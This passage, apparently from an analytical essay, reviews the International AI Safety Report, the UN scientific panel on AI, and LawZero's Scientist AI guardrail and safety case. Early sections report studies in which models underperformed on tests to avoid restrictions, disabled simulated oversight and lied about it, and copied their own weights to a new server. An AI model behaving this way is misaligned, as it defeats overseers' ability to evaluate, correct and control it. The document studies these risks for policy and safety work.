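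That edition again described three camps of experts, but the middle group now saw a "modest-likelihood" risk instead of the interim text's "low-likelihood" one. This may only be an editor's preference, but such a change ought to come with a reason in a document that officials quote.

The October 2025 update added a small number of studies in which commercial models recognised that they were being evaluated and produced outputs that misled the evaluators, for instance by underperforming. But Bengio and colleagues also cited research that found these abilities too unsophisticated to do harm in real use, and they stressed that nearly all the evidence came from laboratories.

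The February 2026 edition includes more examples of this kind. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. Some models scored lower on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had led it to believe were its own weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues also added the deployment setting as a third condition for loss of control, which covers how critical the infrastructure is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. They still concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, since agents lost track of long tasks and usually failed or got caught when they misbehaved.

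The report's verdict on existing systems stayed the same from May 2024 to February 2026, while its evidence moved from theorems about imaginary agents to experiments on products in public use. That is roughly what a scientific review should do, and a series of open letters could not have done it. As the report acknowledges, researchers built the experimental situations to draw out the behaviour, so misbehaviour after an instruction to succeed "at all costs" may be poor evidence of how a model acts in ordinary use. The 2026 verdict also rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the incidents with AI agents on which Bengio briefed the Security Council in September 2026.

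Formal dissent has been rarer than this disagreement would suggest. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the Expert Advisory Panel, recorded his dissent in the interim report. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on democracy, education and human rights. Neither of the full editions has a section for differing views. Perhaps the members were satisfied or saw little point in recording objections to a text their governments had not signed.

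### The evidence dilemma

Of the Report's ideas, governments are most likely to remember the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can improve suddenly, while evidence about the resulting harm takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition adds that bad measures can become entrenched. Bengio wrote in the January 2025 edition that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible".

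The dilemma is mild for many harms. If criminals use AI for fraud, the early cases provide evidence, and the government can respond before most of the damage has happened. But for loss of control or a pathogen designed with AI, the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

The International AI Safety Report describes two partial solutions. Developers can commit in advance to safeguards that take effect if tests reveal a certain capability, so they don't have to apply them until there is some evidence of danger. Or regulators can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence prevents release. "If-then" commitments depend on tests that work, so the finding that models can recognise tests is a problem for them.

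Some companies already act on the dilemma. In 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company did so because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this.

Bengio's story about Fermi and Szilard in his 2023 essay makes much the same argument, but the report's version is more useful to a civil servant because it covers the downsides of acting early as well as those of waiting. It describes the choice well but does not settle the disagreement about probabilities, because it does not estimate how likely either set of downsides is. Someone who considers the chance of catastrophe negligible will see a reason to wait rather than a dilemma.

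### Critics of the scope and the evidence

Pouget and colleagues assessed the project in August 2024, after the interim report. They called it "the most significant step toward a global understanding of risks from advanced AI" so far, then discussed its limitations. They were sympathetic to the project. Kwan Yee Ng had helped write the interim report, and Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, was listed in the Report's secretariat by January 2025.

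Critics objected first to the Report's scope. General-purpose AI is a small part of the field, and the Report leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. It also covers only risks, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits. Bengio had conceded part of this in a note to the interim report, writing that the short timetable had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He promised more on the environment and on the gap between countries that develop AI and countries that don't, and the January 2025 edition has a section on each. He did not concede the point about benefits, which the writers called "vast" and outside their remit.

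Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio's reasons were that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is highest, and that a narrower Report would complement the new UN Panel. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a similar arrangement, with a fast, technical report on advanced AI alongside a slower, broader one from the UN. The change also gives some support to those who complained in 2023 that fear of extinction would crowd out attention to existing harms. The crowding out is partial, because the edition still covers fraud, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs, but it no longer covers problems such as biased lending decisions.

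A second group of objections concerned the evidence. The Report uses only published sources, and much of the best information about advanced AI is held inside companies or classified. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to review the later editions. Fourteen took part in the January 2025 edition and 18 in the next. His team puts an asterisk on every reference that comes from an AI company, or mostly from its employees, so that readers can discount it. Neither measure adds secret data to the Report. The rules also require "high-quality" sources without defining the term, and because many of the papers have not been peer-reviewed, a lot depends on the writers' judgement.

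The report's judgements mostly look careful, but summaries can lose qualifications. The October 2025 update reports that an AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities in a large body of code, meaning flaws the organisers had planted. The executive summary of the 2026 edition, apparently describing the same contest, states that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Both statements are defensible, but a minister who read only the summary would get a stronger impression than the experiment supports.

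Finally, Pouget and colleagues wrote that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and that Britain had laid down the procedures "unilaterally", giving the Chair full editorial control. The UK government says the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true if Britain drafted rules that the others then accepted. Bengio has defended the arrangement on grounds of independence, writing in both the interim and the first full edition that it was important to him that Britain let the scientists work without interference. But independence from governments makes the report depend more on one man's impartiality, and Bengio has strong public views and runs a laboratory working on one of the solutions that the 2026 edition mentions, AI that makes predictions without acting as an agent.

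### What governments have done with it

Ministers now use the field's vocabulary in official documents. In the interim report, Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, wrote of autonomous systems "exceeding human control". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for IT, praised "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments in his foreword to the 2026 edition. Before 2023 these were specialist terms. But both men were introducing the Report around summits their countries were hosting, and a foreword does not commit a government to anything.

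Governments also publicise the Report. The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, presents the findings and names the Australians who contributed. This publicity is less independent than it looks, because the Expert Advisory Panel's terms of reference, in the UK government's list of panel members, commit members to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

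A citation counts for more when the citing document leads to legislation, as happened in California. In June 2025 a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cites the first full edition of Bengio's Report. That September Newsom signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the legislature credited the working group's recommendations in its findings.

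This chain of citations does not establish influence, however. That would require a provision that would probably have been missing or different without the Report. California's legislators had passed a stronger bill in 2024, before the first full edition existed, and Newsom had vetoed it. The California document and the Report also shared experts. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a lead writer of the California document and a member of Bengio's writing group, so he would have known the research in any case. The Report may still have helped legislators defend disputed claims about AI, because it is easier to do so by citing a review with nominees from 30 countries than by citing a colleague's opinion.

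The Report had much less influence on the largest AI law, the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, five months before the first full edition. The two also use "systemic risk" differently. In the Act, it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while in the Report it covers the effects of widespread use, such as unemployment. The 2026 Report warns readers about the difference in a footnote.

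The evidence dilemma has spread further than any of the Report's findings. In its preliminary report, which the UN published before a July 2026 meeting of governments in Geneva, the UN Panel warned policymakers that clear evidence might come too late to use. This is the Report's argument, and a panel appointed by the General Assembly brings it to a far larger audience than 29 countries. But Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the idea may have reached it through him rather than through the Report itself.

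## The UN scientific panel as a test of whether the institutions can last

The Report still relies on a British secretariat and has had only one chair. The UN Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and members from 37 countries, who elected its co-chairs. Of Bengio's newer institutions, the Panel therefore seems the most likely to keep AI safety on governments' agendas after he leaves.

### How the UN Panel came about

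The UN was working towards its own panel while Bengio's team was writing the first editions of the Report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, Guterres convened a temporary advisory body on AI in 2023, and a year later the body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments. Member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The UN Panel would therefore probably exist in some form even if the Report did not.

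On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. The United States did not call for a vote on the resolution, but at the same meeting it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

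The UN Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs on subjects they choose. The reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. A UN office coordinates the secretariat, but nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The UN Panel may not cover military AI, and it takes this to rule out chemical and biological misuse that involves the military domain, which leaves a gap in its account of AI's worst dangers.

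An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. Most are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The panel therefore has company staff among its authors, whereas companies take part in the Report as reviewers.

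### The vote and the election

The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

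The American delegate called the UN Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a warning about what its work might lead to. President Trump was already in office when the resolution passed, so American opposition hardened without a change of government.

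Ukraine supported the UN Panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with Russian institutions. Supporters wanted different things from the panel. Britain asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted them to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop the means to use and govern AI) as a "core issue".

The members held their first meeting on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, and works mainly on how disinformation affects democracies. A single government had given Bengio his earlier post. His election by a group that included Chinese, Russian and Iranian experts is better evidence that scientists outside the Western safety field take him seriously.

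### The preliminary report

The UN had promised an annual report for July 2026, but the document that came out on 1 July was "preliminary". The first comprehensive report was scheduled for 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The panel's members had less than four months to prepare the preliminary report, and in that time they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

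In February, UN News' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026) suggested that such a diverse group might struggle to agree. Ressa told reporters at the launch that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. According to a United Nations transcript, she described the text as "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a little weaker. It refers to "a broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

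The members reported that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. According to one study they cited, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Testing had not kept up with these gains. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and the models may have memorised the answers or may recognise that they are being tested. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

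Most of this was already in the Report. The UN Panel added more on how power over AI is distributed. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

Some of this breadth is useful for safety. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The members give the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language, which a review of only the most advanced models in English would miss. Other findings have little to do with safety in the narrow sense. AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and the screening saved patients' sight because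 clinics were already in place to treat them.

### What the UN Panel took from the Report

The preliminary report lists the 2026 edition of the Report twice in its references. The members cited it for the causes of recent progress and for the point that, without independent testing, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill. They also adopted the evidence dilemma, which they judged "serious but not insurmountable". Bengio's team had described ways to act before the evidence is complete, such as "if-then" commitments, whereas the UN Panel proposed getting evidence sooner through harder tests, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release.

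The UN Panel used the Report, but only two of the 386 entries in its reference list are to the Report, too few to make it the foundation of the Panel's work. The members described existing assessments as valuable but limited by geography, sector or a lack of continuity. They did not name the Report there, although the last description fits it fairly well because it has no permanent institution behind it. The Report's influence is clearest in the passages on testing and control, but, as with the evidence dilemma, Bengio may have brought those ideas to the Panel himself.

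### Geneva and Bridgetown

Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when he introduced the findings, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the UN expected more than 30 of the panel's 40 members to attend. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules, so a government could have praised the science there without having to act on it.

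Bengio's account of an earlier briefing, which he and Ressa gave to the General Assembly on 19 June, gives a better idea of what states wanted to know. He recalled many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. These are reasonable worries for a country that will never train a leading model, but they differ from the fear of losing control of AI that drew Bengio into the subject.

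By November, governments were paying more attention to control. Global Issues reported that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. The summer's report may have helped, but the incidents with AI agents that happened in between are at least as likely a cause.

On 23 November Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected some members of the UN Panel to attend alongside ministers, company leaders and the heads of national safety institutes, but it was not a Panel meeting. Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and asked states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and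 more openness about serious incidents, both of which the UN Panel had found lacking in July.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, kept expectations low. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said of the framework, which countries could use to build up their own safety institutions. He pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

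The summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the global South's AI capacity. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so neither appeal is binding. Gill, whose office also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, had said three days earlier that "action must catch up with the analysis".

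### Three ways to run a scientific assessment

Reporters at the July launch compared the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The two differ in several ways, and the Report differs from both.

| | The Report | The UN Panel | The climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An agreement at Bletchley and a British commission | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Two UN bodies founded it in 1988 |
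| Chair | Britain chose Bengio | Members elect two co-chairs | Governments elect the chair |
| Membership | Writers whom the Chair appoints, with advisers whom countries and international organisations nominate | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | 195 governments, with volunteer scientists as authors |
| Funding | Britain provides the secretariat | Donations from three governments and a philanthropic fund | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments |
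| Breadth | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | The science of climate change, its effects and possible responses |
| Final say on the text | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line for the summary |

Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the text later. Neither AI body has this advantage. But line-by-line approval is slow and often weakens the wording. A climate-style assessment that began when ChatGPT came out would still be unfinished. Bengio gave another reason for keeping governments away from the text. He said at the launch that facts and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", and he cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries.

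The UN Panel avoids that wrangling, but no government has endorsed anything in the preliminary report, and the Panel's members still have to negotiate with each other. Ressa explained that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. This makes the warnings that survive more credible, but it also makes it harder to include warnings about catastrophe, a risk scientists dispute more than almost anything else in the field. The Report's Chair can keep a disputed claim in the text and describe the dispute, which is valuable for as long as people trust the Chair.

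In July, an AFP reporter asked Bengio whether the ban on recommendations would limit the UN Panel too. She said that thirty years ago the climate panel had largely described and explained the science, that this approach hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists remain free to argue for policies outside the UN Panel. This is a fair defence of the division of labour, but it leaves the result up to governments, as with climate change.

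### What could go wrong after Bengio

The UN Panel should be able to survive the loss of a chair. Its members chose Bengio and Ressa and could choose replacements. The climate panel has replaced a chair under worse conditions. Rajendra Pachauri resigned in February 2015, and governments still adopted the Paris climate agreement that December. The Report has no comparable procedure, so Britain would have to pick Bengio's successor.

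The UN Panel's appointments and funding are less secure. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the General Assembly will have to fill the whole panel at once, and any state can demand another vote. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which the panel could not have done its work. If donations dried up, the panel could run out of staff even with its mandate intact. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a conflict-of-interest complaint over the donors.

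The UN Panel could also survive while AI safety fades from its work. The members have named possible subjects for their next briefs: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance measures, and AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The list is open-ended but does not include loss of control. The subject has not faded yet, since Ressa made "control is not guaranteed" one of her three headlines at the launch. Under other chairs, though, the UN Panel could fulfil its mandate and hardly mention it. The mandate's breadth probably helped win those 117 votes, since many governments care more about access to AI than about catastrophe.

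The countries that build frontier AI may also ignore the UN Panel. The United States voted against the appointments, and in September 2026 President Trump had leading executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The US has not disengaged entirely, as two Americans serve on the panel in a personal capacity and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. China voted in favour, and its state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning about deceptive AI at length in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The coverage is good publicity, but it doesn't show whether any Chinese developer or regulator has changed its approach.

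Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they "lose authority and wither" when the two fall out of balance. The UN Panel has more legitimacy than the Report in most of the world but less in Washington, where legitimacy may matter most. The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, by which time Guterres will have left office. Later that year, governments will review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that the UN Panel came from.

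## The case for LawZero as an alternative to warning alone

The Report and the UN Panel can inform governments about what AI agents might do, but neither can build a safer system. Bengio founded LawZero to try to do that. He has explained in several essays and interviews why he thinks warnings aren't enough, beginning with the companies' incentives. At Davos in January 2025 he said of AI agents, "That's where they can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He had also spoken with leaders across the major laboratories. Many shared his concerns, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good, so repeating the warnings was unlikely to make them stop.

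The case for LawZero also rests on how companies train their models. In his September 2026 essay on misbehaving agents, Bengio described two stages. A model first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals, so it picks up patterns of goal-seeking along with facts. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters approve of. Raters may approve of flattery as well as honesty, and staying in operation helps a model with almost any task. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to grow more severe as models improve "unless we revisit the principles" of their training. He had raised a similar question in *Introducing LawZero* when he started the laboratory, asking whether it was still wise to imitate people, with their biases and capacity for deception, once machines approached human competence.

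If Bengio is right about the cause, rules and monitoring can limit the damage, but somebody also has to show that a different kind of training produces capable AI, because regulators can hardly require a safeguard that nobody has built. In his October 2026 letter, he recalled telling himself for years that others would find the fixes before it was too late.

### Money, staff and governance

LawZero (2025) announced its launch in Montreal on 3 June 2025, with more than 15 researchers. Mila had incubated it and stayed on as its operating partner. The first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The early donors gave about US$30 million, which Bengio expected to fund about 18 months of basic research. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the figure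 as $40 million, which is roughly the same sum in Canadian dollars.

On 25 August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, with possible uses in drug discovery, which brought its philanthropic funding to more than US$35 million. By February 2026 LawZero had about 30 employees and planned to have more than 100 within a year, though it expected to spend most of its money on computing. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies Bengio criticises, was donating computing resources.

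Government funding took longer to arrange. When Ottawa first promised support, in early 2026, LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The press mentioned more than C$100 million. On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million.

LawZero (2026) announced "a commitment of up to $300M" in the heading of its own release. The news headline *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) leaves out "up to". Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, said the money is for a larger scientific team, high-capacity computing (part of it in Canada, with the companies Hypertec and 5C) and an office in Berlin. He gave no conditions or payment dates, and did not say how the two governments would split the cost. Conditions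 may well exist, since governments rarely give such sums without any. Until a budget or an annual report records payments, C$300 million is only the most the governments have promised. It is roughly six times what philanthropists had given, so LawZero's plans now depend mainly on money that it may not have received.

The government money has complicated LawZero's account of its independence. In its launch release, LawZero said that nonprofit status would insulate it from "market and government pressures". By December 2026, its home page mentioned only market pressures. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that investing in Scientist AI would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms". He may also care about safety, but these reasons would apply to funding any promising Canadian AI laboratory.

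In January 2026 LawZero named a board chaired by Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel. The other members are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano and John Rose, a former head of Rolls-Royce. Bengio told Goldman that the board would help decide whom to work with, how to share the research and how to stop it becoming "a tool of domination". He runs the laboratory with Sam Ramadori, its co-president and executive director. Unlike the Report, LawZero therefore has people who could manage it and choose a successor if Bengio left, though its scientific programme is still recognisably his.

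### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio had sketched the idea in *AI Scientists* in 2023, two years before the launch, proposing systems that would suggest scientific theories without having goals or taking any action themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a research plan in which Scientist AI could help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI without relying on agents to do it.

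*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a LawZero white paper published in February, gives the fullest plain account of LawZero's approach. It divides agency into three parts: affordances, meaning the actions open to a system; goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence. A chess engine has a goal, because its design favours winning over losing, but it can only move pieces. Danger comes from having a lot of all three parts. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible, modelled on a law of physics, which predicts that an apple will fall whether or not someone is under the tree.

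The first step changes the training data. Most text records what somebody chose to say, and much of it is wrong, so LawZero would rewrite a sentence such as "the Earth is flat" as "this person wrote on this date that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the original is false. Fornasiere and colleagues call this contextualization. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would still be stated as facts. If the internet filled up with flat-Earth posts, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat them, while Scientist AI would mostly learn about the people who write them.

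The system then treats the truth of a claim as an unknown, which it estimates from all the evidence. A user who asks a factual question should get that estimate instead of an imitation of what people would say. For this to work, the system needs training on factual statements about subjects where nobody has measured anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whenever the system explains why someone wrote X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. The paper assumes that this behavior will carry over to subjects with little direct evidence, and says the assumption needs testing.

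The second step restricts what training may reward. Developers would fix the data in advance and adjust the system only according to how well it explains that data, never according to what happened after people used its answers. If developers rewarded a forecasting system whenever a bank it had called shaky later failed, the system could earn rewards by frightening depositors into a bank run. It would gain nothing from causing one if developers graded it only on a fixed set of past data. This property, called consequence invariance, excludes most reinforcement learning and also subtler feedback, such as choosing between saved versions of a model by how well each performed in use.

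Forecasts can still affect what they forecast. If Scientist AI put the chance of a bank run at 80%, depositors might panic and make that estimate about right, while a published estimate of 5% might keep them calm and also turn out about right. LawZero proposes asking the model during training how likely a run would be if its answer were 80%, and how likely if it were 5%. Separate code, which people can inspect, would then choose among the answers that would still be accurate after people reacted to them. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

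In the third part of the design, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. If the question is whether a drug will treat a disease, the generator might suggest that the drug blocks a certain enzyme and that the enzyme drives the disease. The estimator would judge how likely each claim is, and how likely the drug is to work if both are true. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the design requires only the estimator to be neutral. This follows an old idea in computer science, in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The design also puts the reasoning into sentences that people can read, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect to make a hidden goal easier to find.

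Bengio and colleagues also predicted in 2025 that Scientist AI would become safer as developers gave it more computing power, because its training problem has one best solution and more computing should bring the system closer to it. They contrasted this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as they grew. The prediction is attractive because it would mean the race for computing power improves safety instead of threatening it, but it depends on the best solution being the honest one.

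### A guardrail with numbers

LawZero wants Scientist AI to work first as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Suppose an agent managing a firm's computers proposes to delete 40,000 old files. The guardrail estimates a 3% chance that this would destroy records the firm needs. The firm has set its threshold at 1%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The agent then proposes to move the files to an archive for 30 days. The estimated risk drops to 0.2%, so the guardrail allows the move.

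A sensible threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose losing the records would cost the firm $100,000 and blocking a harmless clean-up would cost $1,000 in delay. Allowing an action with a 3% risk would then cost $3,000 on average, while blocking it would cost $970, because the block would be unnecessary in 97% of cases. The two costs are equal at a risk of about 1%. If $10 million were at stake, the threshold would have to be about 0.01%. Bengio and colleagues left the choice of threshold to "our risk tolerances", so a technically perfect guardrail could still allow any action whose risk its owner was willing to accept.

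A fixed threshold also goes wrong when harm is likely anyway. If a hospital patient has a 20% chance of dying tonight and an agent proposes waking the doctor, which would cut the chance to 12%, a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. The guardrail in the 2026 safety paper avoids this by comparing the action with doing nothing. It takes the log-odds of harm if the action goes ahead, subtracts the log-odds if it does not, and blocks the action only if the difference exceeds a threshold. For waking the doctor, the difference is about −0.6, so the guardrail allows it. For the deleted files, assuming a 0.1% chance of losing the records anyway, the difference is about 3.4, which means deletion multiplies the odds of harm by 31.

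False alarms could make such a system too burdensome to use. Suppose a firm's agents propose 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A guardrail that catches nine of the 10 and blocks 1% of the rest would stop about 1,009 actions, 1,000 of them harmless. Having people review them at five minutes each would take 84 hours of work a day. Staff who see more than 100 false alarms for each real one may also start approving everything. The firm could raise the threshold for blocking so that the guardrail stopped only 100 harmless actions, but it might then catch six harmful ones instead of nine.

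Catastrophes are a further difficulty because the threshold for them would have to be tiny. Researchers would need millions of comparable cases to check an estimate of one in a million, and there are none for an event that has never happened. Developers can therefore test a guardrail more thoroughly on minor risks than on catastrophic ones.

### The safety case of 2026

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of thinking more than any one breakthrough, and he admitted that few people working on catastrophic AI risk shared his confidence. Outsiders could not yet check the full argument behind his optimism, because LawZero did not publish its formal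 safety case until July.

The safety case concerns the predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified serious harm above a set limit. They consider harms that nobody could cause by luck. To help cause one, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many separate questions.

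The main result is that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, counting all the predictors that a random starting point could give. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

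The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on how large C and R are. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a coordinated pattern of underestimates is very rare. Rarity alone would prove little, since good predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training still finds them, so they compare only predictors with the same training error. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences and so does not favour a dangerous predictor over an equally accurate harmless one. Accuracy and danger could still be linked by accident. For example, the mechanisms that make a network good at predicting schemers might also make it more likely to scheme. Bengio and colleagues allow for such links, but only measurement can show how strong they are.

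The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, poisoned training data, interactions between several predictors, or any agent built on top of a predictor. It also doesn't cover adversarial questions. That is a serious omission for a guardrail, because the agent it checks may be misaligned and could describe its plans in whatever way made them look harmless.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the paper, LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It mentions misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the system, but not adversarial questions. It also quotes Iulian Serban, its director of research and development, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring advanced models. LawZero's home page goes further, stating in the present tense that the system "operates without hidden goals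 or preferences", although LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working product.

### What LawZero has built and tested

In the experiment on LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere, Bengio and four others tested existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, rather than Scientist AI. They disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a chosen sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as developers do in a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. Then they asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence it was processing when they disturbed its activity.

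All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two kinds apart. One model, Qwen3-32B, could tell them apart to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. Its accuracy fell when, as a control, the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests that it already associated each kind with the right name. Because developers use dropout in training, a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave accordingly. This possibility is a reason to distrust tests of current models, so it supports Bengio's account of the problem more than his solution.

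The July 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. According to the accompanying release, LawZero "proposes concrete experiments" to check the assumptions. LawZero described Nvidia's donated computing as essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale, so much of this work still lay ahead in July. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It therefore remains to be shown whether a Scientist AI guardrail catches more harmful actions, with fewer false alarms, than an ordinary language model instructed to look for them.

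### Objections and replies

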